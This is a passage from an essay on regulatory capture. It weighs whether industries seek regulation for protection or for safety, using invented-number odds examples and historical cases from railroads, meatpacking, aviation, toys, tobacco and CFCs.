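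The public interest is hard to define too. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests taking it from laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works for judging whether an agency has strayed from its law, but not for judging a company's request for a new law, because that law doesn't exist yet. Companies may also influence what officials take the public interest to be. *Technology, Regulation, and Capture* describes how lobbyists in digital trade policy built on ideas that policymakers already held, and how the resulting framing entered research and law. The policy then appears to rest on a consensus, so an outsider may see no departure from the public interest.

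People who agree on the public interest may still disagree about how far a rule must depart from it to count as captured. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* finds no accepted standard for whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection is enough. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a safety rule prevents 500 dollars' worth of accidents and costs 200, so the public gains 300. A company then persuades lawmakers to require its own testing method, which adds 100 dollars to the cost. The public still gains 200, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. If the method added 400 dollars, the public would lose 100 and be better off without the rule, which they would call strong capture.

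Their definition also covers industries that get rules weakened, which they call corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws for the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Replacing state laws with a national one is called preemption. A company that asks for a national law may therefore be asking for less regulation overall. To find out, one has to check which state laws the national law would remove.

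Wang (2026), in *In Defense of the Revolving Door*, discusses a 2025 article that applies the definition to immigration law. She adds that the word "capture" already implies that the wishes of the regulated are an illegitimate basis for policy. That is a reason to avoid the word until someone has met the standard.

### What the classic accounts may miss

Elettra Bietti of Northeastern University and Anne Bellon of the École Polytechnique think the classic accounts of capture are too narrow. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) describes their argument that governments increasingly depend on technology platforms and AI companies, whose control of information and digital infrastructure gives them a new way to shape the law. They call this technological capture. They also criticise the older accounts for encouraging weak regulation, which let technology companies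 grow. Carpenter and Moss had likewise complained that scholars moved too quickly from finding capture to recommending deregulation.

If Bietti and Bellon are right, a company may get the rule it wants without asking for it. Officials might rely on its software, or on its figures because they have no others. Most of the observations in the table would not reveal this, because they start from a request. But Bietti and Bellon define technological capture as a "loose assemblage" of methods of influence, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. Carpenter and Moss's standard would still require proof that the company meant to change the rule.

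Bietti and Bellon propose giving regulators more technical expertise, designing enforcement that can keep up with changing markets, and spreading out the platforms' power through their own networks. The added expertise would also help with the tests described here, since a regulator with its own experts depends less on a company's account of the danger.

### An example with invented numbers

We can combine several observations by updating the odds that protection, rather than safety, explains an industry's request for regulation. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each observation multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if protection is the true explanation, divided by the chance of seeing it if safety is.

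| Observation | Likelihood under protection | Likelihood under safety | Odds afterwards, protection to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company asks after an accident | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 to 1 |
| It supports a rule that spares small rivals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 to 5 |
| It asks for an antitrust exemption | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 to 5 |

The accident doesn't change the odds, because both kinds of company would ask for regulation after one. A company that wants protection seldom supports a rule that spares small rivals, so this observation divides the odds of protection relative to safety by five. An antitrust exemption lets competitors make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. A cartel would want one, but so might companies that wanted to slow a dangerous race together, so it only doubles the odds of protection. The odds are now 2 to 5, which makes the probability of protection 2 out of 7,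 or about 29 percent.

The calculation assumes that the observations are independent once one knows why the company is asking, but they may not be. A company planning a cartel with its large rivals might spare the small ones to avoid a fight. If every company that wanted protection and spared small rivals also asked for the exemption, the 0.6 would become 1. The odds of protection would then be 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent.

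The example also leaves out the power explanation. A leader racing against other large companies has little reason to burden small ones, so suppose that the likelihoods for power are the same as for safety. If all three explanations start equally likely, the probability of protection falls to about 17 percent, and those of safety and power rise to about 42 percent each. Evidence against protection therefore doesn't show that a company cares only about safety.

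### Why famous cases mislead

People usually judge the starting odds from cases they have heard of, and writers choose cases that make a point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that industries oppose 900 of 1,000 proposed safety rules and ask for the other 100. Of those requests, 30 are for protection and 70 for safety. Writers ignore the 900 opposed rules. They retell 20 of the 30 requests for protection, because a hidden motive makes a good story, and only 5 of the 70 for safety. Their readers hear of 25 requests, 80 percent of them for protection, although the true share is 30 percent.

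Some famous cases also look weaker after closer study. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter discuss the radio broadcasters described earlier and the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling at the time of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Industry did influence the agency, but voters and elected legislators also pushed it in a pro-industry direction and gave it aims that may have been incompatible. These re-examinations don't show how common capture is either, because the researchers started with cases that were already famous.

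A better method is to count the rules that industries oppose as well as those they ask for. Moss and Carpenter think that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Spending on climate lobbying also leans toward opposition. Leippold and colleagues found that listed American companies spent an average of $277,155 a year lobbying against climate action and $184,564 lobbying for it, so about 60 percent of the money was against. The money in favor came more from companies that focused on green innovation. Those companies could be seeking protection from competitors, but people who worry about the climate may also be more likely to start or join them.

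One also has to count the companies that kept quiet. Suppose 200 companies stood to gain from the rules they could ask for and 800 stood to lose, and 40 of those that would gain asked. If only 10 of the losers asked, the companies that would gain were 16 times as likely to ask. If 160 of the losers asked, the two groups were equally likely to ask, and profit would not predict requests. The 40 profitable requests are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether profit predicts requests.

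The starting probability can matter more than the observations. If 30 percent of requests are for protection, the observations in the previous example lower the probability of protection to about 15 percent. Someone who started from the 80 percent rate in the famous cases would end at about 62 percent.

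## Railroads, meatpacking and aviation

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the first major US federal regulatory agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to supervise the railroads. Early historians described the act as a victory for farmers over railroad monopolies. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued instead that the railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation, because their cartels kept collapsing and they wanted the government to hold them together.

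### What the railroads wanted and what they got

On long routes between big cities, such as Chicago and New York, several railroads competed for the same freight. They formed cartels, often by pooling, which means sharing traffic or revenue in agreed proportions, but members kept breaking the agreements, and rates rose and fell sharply. On short routes, a farm town often had only one railroad, which charged close to the monopoly price. A farmer could pay more to send grain part of the way along a line than a merchant paid for the whole distance.

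Several states limited railroad rates in the 1870s and 1880s. Murray Rothbard's libertarian history *The Progressive Era* dates the railroads' turn towards federal regulation to the summer of 1877. In his account, state rules differed too much and could not control rates on shipments that crossed state borders. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wabash* that only the federal government could regulate such rates.

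Two bills were already competing in Congress. John Reagan of Texas had first introduced his in the House in 1878. It banned pooling and forbade a railroad to charge more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same track. Senator Shelby Cullom's bill was more favourable to the railroads. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) summarises an account in which the railroads opposed both of Reagan's restrictions and preferred a commission to fixed rules enforced by courts. The final Act gave them the commission, but it also banned pooling, limited short-haul rates and made railroads publish their rates.

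The ban on pooling is awkward for Kolko's account, since it outlawed the main tool of the cartels that the railroads supposedly wanted the government to enforce. Requiring railroads to publish their rates could still have helped them by preventing secret undercutting. Kolko conceded that the railroads did not start the movement for federal regulation. Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* quotes him on disagreements among railroad men at House hearings in 1882. It also objects that businessmen who prefer voluntary collaboration to competition have not thereby rejected the free market. On that view, a railroad that wanted the law to leave its pools alone was not asking for regulation.

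### How a limit on short-haul rates could raise profits

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) showed in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* that the short-haul rule could help both farmers and railroads. Suppose two railroads compete between two cities, and each also runs the only line to a farm town. Carrying a load costs 40 dollars on every route. The city market works like the earlier two-company example, so each railroad carries 20 loads at 60 dollars. On its own town line, each carries 15 loads at the monopoly price of 70 dollars and would lose one load for every 2 dollars it added to the price.

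The law now bars railroads from charging more for the short haul than for the long haul. When a railroad carries an extra load between the cities, the long-haul price falls, and the railroad has to cut the price on its town line too. Each railroad therefore carries fewer loads between the cities, much as it would in a cartel, and both prices settle at 64 dollars.

| | Long-haul price | Short-haul price | Each railroad's long-haul profit | Each railroad's short-haul profit | Total |
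|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $60 | $70 | $400 | $450 | $850 |
| After the rule | $64 | $64 | $432 | $432 | $864 |

Farmers pay 6 dollars less per load, each railroad earns 14 dollars more, and merchants shipping between the cities pay 4 dollars more. The railroads don't need to agree with each other, but they gain only if each expects its own shipments to affect the long-haul price. If competition were so strong that neither did, the long-haul price would not change and the rule would cost them money.

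### Share prices and votes in Congress

To find out which had happened, Gilligan and colleagues compared monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five regional groups of railroads, and for a group of coal companies that shipped over short routes, with those of the wider market. They looked at the months around the *Wabash* decision and around the commission's first steps to enforce the short-haul rule in the spring of 1887. Over the two periods together, the coal shares gained 15.8 percent more than expected. The railroads gained too, by between 2.3 percent in Iowa and 13.1 percent in the South.

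The Southern railroads already had the most successful private cartel of the period, so on Kolko's theory they needed the government least. Gilligan and colleagues found no sign that railroads with unstable cartels gained more. Railroads with high returns on capital did gain more, which fits the short-haul explanation because high returns suggest many monopoly routes. But this comparison used only five groups of railroads. In a revised 1990 analysis, they found that some of the commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule had reduced the railroads' gains, which casts doubt on how much the rule mattered.

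Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that railroad shares rose significantly with the Act and fell in the 1890s when court decisions severely restricted the commission's powers. She concluded that the evidence supports the view that railroads welcomed regulation as a way to enforce their cartels. But the courts also weakened the short-haul rule in that decade, so the fall in share prices fits both explanations.

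Neither study can establish when investors learned the news. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that stock-price tests had little ability to detect their effects, because investors had usually anticipated the announcements. Kolko, and Poole and Rosenthal, think that even before *Wabash*, Congress was going to pass some railroad law. If investors thought so too, part of the rise in the autumn of 1886 had another cause.

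In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast argued that a law had to win a majority in both chambers of Congress, and that different interests were strong in each. They concluded that the Interstate Commerce Act divided its benefits between railroads and short-haul shippers, and therefore rejected both the pure cartel and the pure public interest explanations.

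Poole and Rosenthal reanalysed the same votes. They placed each representative on a scale based on his votes on all subjects, and found that this position predicted his railroad votes better than measures of railroad and farm interests in his district. The South mattered most. The House preferred Reagan's bill to Cullom's by 134 votes to 104, but members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for it, while the other members voted 100 to 77 against it. Those Southerners also tended to oppose large Northern corporations on other questions. Their loyalties had economic roots but extended well beyond short-haul rates.

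Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, reports that the commission at first favoured long-haul railroads but gradually came to serve shippers, and that its refusal to raise rates as costs rose eventually forced railroads into insolvency. The protection explanation therefore fits what the railroads wanted, which was protection from competition, better than it fits the law they got. The safety explanation hardly applies, because the main complaint was about prices.

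### Trucks under the railroads' regulator

In 1935 the railroads supported a law that put trucks under the Interstate Commerce Commission. Trucks were taking much of their business, and *Sunsetting the ICC* explains that unregulated truckers could undercut railroad rates. The law gave the commission control over entry into trucking and over rates, and truckers already in business received permits under a grandfather clause. Farmers, who depended on cheap trucking, won an exemption for trucks carrying unprocessed farm products.

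The law also let the commission limit drivers' hours, which had a real safety purpose. But limiting the number of trucking companies did little for safety, and the railroads were asking for a rule against a substitute for rail, as they had with the state weight limits that Stigler studied. This is strong evidence for the protection explanation.

Yet the trucking companies gained most, and the railroads went on losing freight to them. Once the truckers had permits that newcomers couldn't easily get, they defended the system. In the fight over the 1980 law, they warned that deregulation would lead to cut-throat competition (Kretovich 1986, *The Effect of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980*).

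### Chicago beef and German pork

From the 1870s, refrigerated rail cars let the big Chicago packers, Armour, Swift and Morris, slaughter cattle in one place and ship the carcasses east. This "dressed beef" cost less than beef from cattle shipped live to local slaughterhouses. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces both the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 partly to the fears of local slaughterers, who were losing business, and of farmers, who sold their livestock to the packers.

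Local butchers said dressed beef was unsafe and persuaded some states to restrict it. Minnesota required a local inspector to see each animal within 24 hours before slaughter, which excluded all dressed beef from other states. A federal court struck the law down in *In re Barber* (1889). Virginia charged a cent a pound to inspect fresh meat from 100 or more miles away. According to the Federal Reporter, an agent of Armour challenged that charge and won. Both were nominally health laws, but they kept out distant meat whether or not it was healthy.

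The packers had a different problem abroad, where Germany and other European countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881 over trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasitic worm in undercooked pork. The disease was a real danger in Germany, where people often ate pork raw. Spiekermann (2010), in *Dangerous Meat*, counts 8,500 documented cases before 1880, and epidemics that each killed dozens. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, reports that American meat exports fell from 134 million dollars in 1881 to 69 million in 1882. European farmers also wanted protection, and Newman thinks politicians found a health ban easier to defend than a tariff.

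The packers hesitated to ask for inspection because it might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. In 1884 one of their lobbyists proposed a voluntary system that the packers would pay for, but Congress did not adopt it. By 1890 they wanted taxpayers to pay. Armour's lobbyist then persuaded Congress to let inspectors work in Chicago instead of at the ports, and to limit inspection of salted meat to shipments for countries that demanded it.

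The 1891 Act required inspection of animals and carcasses for export and offered inspection for meat sold between states. Several countries lifted their bans, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Newman also notes that the number of American slaughtering and packing firms fell from 1,367 to 1,080 between 1889 and 1899, after rising in the previous decade. He attributes the fall partly to inspectors' preference for large plants, but refrigeration and the depression of the 1890s could also have closed small slaughterhouses.

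The packers' conduct after 1891 counts against the safety explanation. Newman writes that when inspectors condemned diseased animals, the packers tried to recover their losses by secretly selling some of the meat to Americans. Congress made that a punishable offence in 1895. The packers wanted a government stamp because it could restore buyers' trust when a private guarantee could not, but they cared more about the stamp than about the safety of the meat.

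### *The Jungle* and the bill for inspection

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel that described rotten meat and filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, and meat sales fell. The Agriculture Department's investigators accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation, but two officials President Theodore Roosevelt sent to Chicago reported dirty tables and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. Newman thinks the two officials told the president what he wanted to hear.

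Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection of all meat sold between states or abroad, with the packers paying for it. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers at the House hearings, said the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller companies without inspectors never bore the loss of condemned animals, and asked Congress to bring those companies into the system.

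Wilson's two requests have different explanations. Inspecting only the large packers was like the safety test in the earlier example, which only the large company had to carry out, and even a company that cared about safety would want its rivals to face the same inspectors. The demand that taxpayers pay is more clearly self-interested, since free inspection gave the packers a guarantee at public expense.

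The packers' allies in the House rewrote the bill so that taxpayers paid for inspections. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers then fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6 to more than 9 percent of its net worth. The new sanitary rules cost less for packers with modern plants than for small companies that had to rebuild. The fall in the number of packers is surprisingly large, however, because Newman also says the Agriculture Department was inspecting more plants than before.

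Kolko describes the packers as friends of regulation who welcomed its effect on their small competitors. Newman shares his suspicion of the Act but rejects part of his story. The packers did not start the campaign for the law, and they accepted it only after removing the parts that threatened them, so their request was largely defensive, though still profitable.

Other historians think the public gained as well. Law points out that inspection could favour large packers and still make the meat market work better. He cites Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who estimate that the government's campaign against Texas fever, a cattle disease, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times its cost. That supports federal control of animal disease, but it doesn't measure what the 1906 inspection rules achieved. Newman replies that cooking made most diseased meat safe, and quotes an industry estimate that the Act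 added three to five cents a pound to the price.

### Distillers and temperance campaigners

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in the same year, banning mislabelled and adulterated food and medicine from interstate trade. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would embarrass the makers of cheaper blended whiskey. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union wanted action against patent medicines, unregulated remedies that often contained alcohol. Liquor producers and campaigners against drink therefore supported the same law, much as in Yandle's theory.

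Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, tested three explanations of the Act: that it solved a real problem for consumers, that it favoured certain producers, and that officials and journalists created the demand for it. They compared a 1903 Senate vote on whether to consider a similar bill with the 1906 vote that passed the Senate's bill. Support rose from 32 percent of senators in 1903 to 71 percent in 1906.

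In both 1903 and 1906, senators from states that made straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes than otherwise similar senators. In 1903, senators from states that made blended whiskey or a lot of patent medicine were significantly less likely to vote yes. By 1906 that difference was no longer statistically significant, and senators from states where the temperance union was strong had become significantly more likely to vote yes. Between the two votes, *Collier's* magazine had exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and the first instalments of *The Jungle* had appeared.

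Law and Libecap therefore find some truth in all three explanations. Producers had sought rules against their competitors for years but had blocked one another. Makers of two kinds of baking powder, for example, fought over every draft. Public alarm broke the deadlock. The whiskey results rest on three states for blended and four for straight, so they might reflect something else those states had in common.

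Differing state rules gave national food companies another reason to support the law. A Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that a company needed a lawyer in each state to follow the rules, and some companies hoped a federal law would override stricter state laws.

Few of the Act's supporters got what they expected from it. Harvey Wiley, the head of the Bureau of Chemistry, which enforced the Act, at first favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives. His successors did not, and the law placed few restrictions on new companies. The bureau did help some food makers improve their products, but not the ones who had expected to profit from the law. Patent medicines, which had alarmed the public most, largely escaped control because prosecutors found fraud hard to prove. Because the producers sought advantages they mostly did not get, their eventual gains are a poor guide to their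 motives.

### Two requests from the airline industry

American aviation companies asked for federal regulation twice within about a decade, and their two requests were very different.

In the early 1920s no federal law required a pilot to hold a licence or an aircraft to pass an inspection. Many pilots flew old military planes at fairs, and their crashes frightened the public. Manufacturers, through the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, campaigned for federal licensing, as did companies that hoped to carry mail and passengers. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Congress argued for years over whether the law should cover flights within a single state and whether one department should run both military and civil aviation.

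The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and maintain lighted airways. It did not limit the number of airlines or control their fares, so any company that met the standards could fly. The number of airline passengers rose from about 6,000 in 1926 to more than 170,000 in 1929. Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in 1927 and government mail contracts probably account for much of that growth, so the increase is weak evidence that licensing won the public's trust.

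The aviation industry's request for regulation is the best example here of companies wanting a law because the public couldn't tell careful operators from careless ones. The companies also had commercial reasons. Manufacturers wanted to sell new aircraft, which had to compete with cheap old military planes, and the airways were a subsidy. But the rule dealt directly with the danger, and it applied to the companies that asked for it.

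By the mid-1930s the airlines' main complaint was competition. They had to bid against each other for mail contracts, and some offered to carry mail for almost nothing to win a route. The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, told Congress that investors had lost about half of the $120 million they had put into the industry. Supporters of regulation also argued that airlines in financial trouble would neglect safety, which had drawn attention after a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The main dispute was over which agency should regulate the airlines.

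The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave a new federal authority control over routes and fares. Existing airlines received certificates for the routes they already flew, while a newcomer had to show that the public needed its service. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board turned down all 79 applications from companies to enter the industry. Mergers had reduced the sixteen original trunk airlines to ten by 1978.

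Passengers paid for this protection through higher fares. Airlines that flew only within California were outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control, and a Senate subcommittee found in 1975 that their fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco was less than half the fare between Boston and Washington, a route of similar length. The protected airlines spent much of the extra revenue on the additional flights that Peltzman described.

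The airlines' 1938 request for regulation supports the protection explanation, though historians disagree about how strongly. Some see an established industry using safety to justify a cartel. Others see an unstable young industry that depended on mail payments and couldn't attract investors without some assurance about its routes. Even if the second group is right about 1938, that reason for regulation had weakened long before the 1970s, when most airlines still opposed deregulation, although United, the largest, supported it.

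Starting in 1978, Congress ended control over airline routes and fares but kept the licensing of pilots and aircraft that had begun in 1926. The rate of fatal accidents continued to fall, so those limits on competition do not seem to have been necessary for safety.

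## Toys, tobacco, refrigerants, social media and crypto

Since the 1970s several large companies have asked for rules about dangers in their own products, often during a scandal or a run of lawsuits. These requests are more recent than those of the railroads and meatpackers and have left better evidence, including thousands of one company's internal documents. Because these cases are famous, they can't show how common such requests are.

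### Mattel and the toy tests

In 2007 companies recalled a series of toys contaminated with lead, which can damage children's brains. Mattel, the largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price made six of them, according to Claims Journal (2009). The Handmade Toy Alliance (2009), a group of small makers, reported that Mattel had recalled 12.7 million toys since 2007 for lead paint or other hazards. In response, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. The act set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and required companies to have independent laboratories test products for children aged 12 and under.

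Mattel then asked to do this testing itself. The Act let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, found that the laboratory would protect children at least as well as an outside one. The laboratory also had to be "firewalled", or protected from pressure by the rest of the company. The Commission quietly approved Mattel's request in the summer of 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*. In April 2010 it voted unanimously to approve two more of the company's laboratories, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

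Other companies also benefited. According to In Compliance Magazine, the laboratories approved with Mattel's two included one owned by MeadWestvaco, a packaging company, and one owned by a Chinese printer. By then the Commission had recognised 11 firewalled laboratories and nearly 250 independent ones.

Testing cost small makers more per toy. In a hypothetical case where testing one design costs 1,000 dollars, a company that makes 100,000 copies pays one cent a toy, while a workshop that makes 200 pays 5 dollars. Mattel would have had this advantage even if it had used the same outside laboratories as everyone else, and its own laboratories, which it had run for about 25 years, increased it. The case resembles the earlier example, in which a safety test cost a large company 3 dollars a unit and its small competitor 12.

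Learning Resources (2010), a maker of educational toys, complained on its blog that other companies couldn't afford laboratories like Mattel's. One reader replied that she was closing her business, largely because of the law. Such complaints show that the law imposed real costs on some makers, but not how many closed. In 2011 Congress excused the smallest makers from some outside testing.

Michael Green, who ran the Center for Environmental Health, told California Apparel News (*CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*) that approval of its in-house laboratories gave Mattel a competitive advantage. He worried more that a regulator with few staff would struggle to monitor a laboratory inside a factory, especially one overseas. But he accepted that an on-site laboratory might find and fix problems sooner. If he was right, the exemption could have made toys safer while saving Mattel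 money.

Mattel's application for the exemption is poor evidence of its motive, because any company with a good laboratory would rather not pay outsiders to repeat its work, whether or not it wants to burden small rivals. Its position on relief for small makers would be better evidence. Mattel may also have gained from the Act without having sought it, since its own recalls were part of the reason Congress passed it.

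### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco, arguing that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sued together with four other manufacturers. In March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with them that Congress had never given the agency this power. Philip Morris soon began campaigning for a law that would give the FDA authority over tobacco.

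Philip Morris denied that it had changed its mind. Existing law let the FDA approve drugs and devices only if they were safe and effective, so the agency would have had to ban cigarettes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, the company wanted a separate tobacco law that would respect an adult's decision to smoke. Its lawyers drafted model bills, and the company supplied members of Congress with wording.

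Much of what outsiders know about this campaign comes from *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005). McDaniel and Malone searched the internal documents that Philip Morris had to release after a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states, and found about 3,000 relevant ones, most of them from 2000 and 2001. The documents show in detail what the company wanted from Congress. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in June 2009, differed from what the company wanted in several ways.

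| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act provided |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Large picture warnings on the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Legal | Banned |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it entirely | Power to reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit |
| Less harmful cigarettes | A test of the benefit to each smoker | A test of the effect on the whole population |
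| State laws | Keep the 1965 clause that overrode some of them | States can restrict advertising but not set product standards |

Philip Morris supported the Act anyway. It also benefited because the Act's ban on flavoured cigarettes exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of the American cigarette market. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people saw the exemption as a concession in return for the company's support.

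#### Why the rivals objected

Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. Its largest competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, together sold about 38 percent and opposed the bill. A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News (*Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*) that an earlier version, which the Senate passed in 2004, was the most anti-competitive bill in decades. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Oneindia (2007).

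Philip Morris's rivals argued that if a law makes it hard to advertise, smokers tend to keep buying the brands they know, and they knew Marlboro best. An analyst told Oneindia that the rivals didn't want "the clock to stop" while Camel had 10 percent of the market.

The Act also required FDA approval for any new cigarette unless the manufacturer could show that it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale or only a minor modification of it. Products on the market by 15 February 2007 needed no approval. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, count this exemption among the Act's faults. Yandle regards such exemptions as a clue to bootleggers.

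The journalist Jacob Grier described how this affected Hestia, a start-up cigarette maker. In June 2012 Hestia applied to have its cigarette accepted as equivalent to Natural American Spirits, a Reynolds brand. Nearly two years later, the FDA had still not decided whether Hestia had proved that Natural American Spirits were on sale early enough, and Hestia was looking for old invoices and magazine advertisements. A barrier to new cigarettes may be good for public health, but it also protects companies whose cigarettes are already on sale.

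Advertising limits can suit a whole industry too. In 1970 health campaigners and tobacco companies cooperated on a law that removed cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Until then, broadcasters had carried free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements. Glantz and his co-authors write that these messages had influenced people more than the advertisements did, and that the messages disappeared once the advertisements were gone.

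#### What the company said in private

Before publicly explaining why it supported regulation, Philip Morris held 12 focus groups, whose members found business reasons more believable than moral ones. The company then chose to talk mainly about stability, predictability and the choices of informed adults. Its admission that regulation would be good for business was therefore based on market research, though people may take such an admission as candour.

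The explanation inside the company was different. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice-president, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to have people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. In a poll, half of adults had an unfavourable view of the company, but only 35 percent did when they knew it supported FDA regulation. McDaniel and Malone write that its bad reputation hurt its share price, political influence and employees' morale. A better reputation might also help with juries, and Philip Morris cited its support for regulation in its defence against a federal racketeering lawsuit.

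The company also had a defensive reason to ask for regulation. It expected Congress to regulate tobacco sooner or later and wanted to act early, because it thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one.

The documents also show that one of Philip Morris's lawyers told a member of Congress that the other companies' opposition would keep the bill from looking "pro-tobacco". The company hid its support for two bills in 2001 for a similar reason. Its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points and letters for the sponsor of one of them.

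McDaniel and Malone describe no document in which managers planned to use the law to lock in Marlboro's lead, the explanation outsiders preferred. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the managers knew by then that lawyers and researchers might one day read their memos, and the company may not have needed to write down something so obvious. The collection contained only 115 documents from 2003 and none from 2004, when Philip Morris accepted a stricter bill, so it can't show why the company did so. McDaniel and Malone think the company probably knew the bill would fail. But it kept supporting similar bills until one became law, which suggests it was willing to be regulated.

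The safety explanation fits poorly with the documents and with the conduct of Philip Morris, which opposed two measures that a company wanting fewer deaths would have accepted. In November 2001 the National Cancer Institute reported that light cigarettes did not reduce health risks. Four large health groups asked manufacturers to stop using the word "light", and Philip Morris refused. The company also opposed letting the FDA reject a supposedly safer cigarette if it would lead more people to smoke.

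Health campaigners disagreed about whether to accept the compromise. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the large medical charities backed the Act, and the campaign later joined ten other groups in defending it in court when Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to block parts of it (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Eleven Health & Consumer Groups Urge Federal Court*, 2009). Glantz and his co-authors welcomed the picture warnings and the new freedom for states, but feared that smokers would trust cigarettes more once the FDA regulated them. In Philip Morris's own earlier polling, 63 percent of Americans had agreed that such regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

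### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which DuPont sold under the name Freon, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from dangerous ultraviolet light. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

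DuPont first opposed any limits on CFCs. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how many customers, including Johnson Wax, dropped CFCs from their sprays without waiting, and how the American government then banned most such uses. The ban helped European producers, who went on selling CFCs for aerosols, while American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

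The danger seemed to recede in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Its scientists had already identified several, but some were too toxic and the rest too expensive to compete with CFCs while CFCs were legal.

#### The change of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that stopping chlorine from accumulating would take an 85 percent reduction. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. One of them also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry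 acted. That September DuPont announced that it supported international limits on CFCs.

By then CFCs were a poor business. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large chemical companies had the skill and the hundreds of millions of dollars to develop them, so competition would be weaker. A producer that sold half as much at five times the price would have two and a half times the revenue, though the substitutes also cost more to make.

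No customer would pay the substitutes' higher prices while CFCs were available, so the substitutes would sell only if a law restricted CFCs. Refrigerator makers had little reason to fight such a law over price. To use invented numbers, if a 500-dollar refrigerator contains 2 dollars' worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds 18 dollars, less than 4 percent of the refrigerator's cost. The makers worried more that a quick ban would make their existing equipment useless.

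The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, who lacked the technology to make the substitutes. During the treaty negotiations, DuPont's support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage, because the company did not want a repeat of the aerosol ban.

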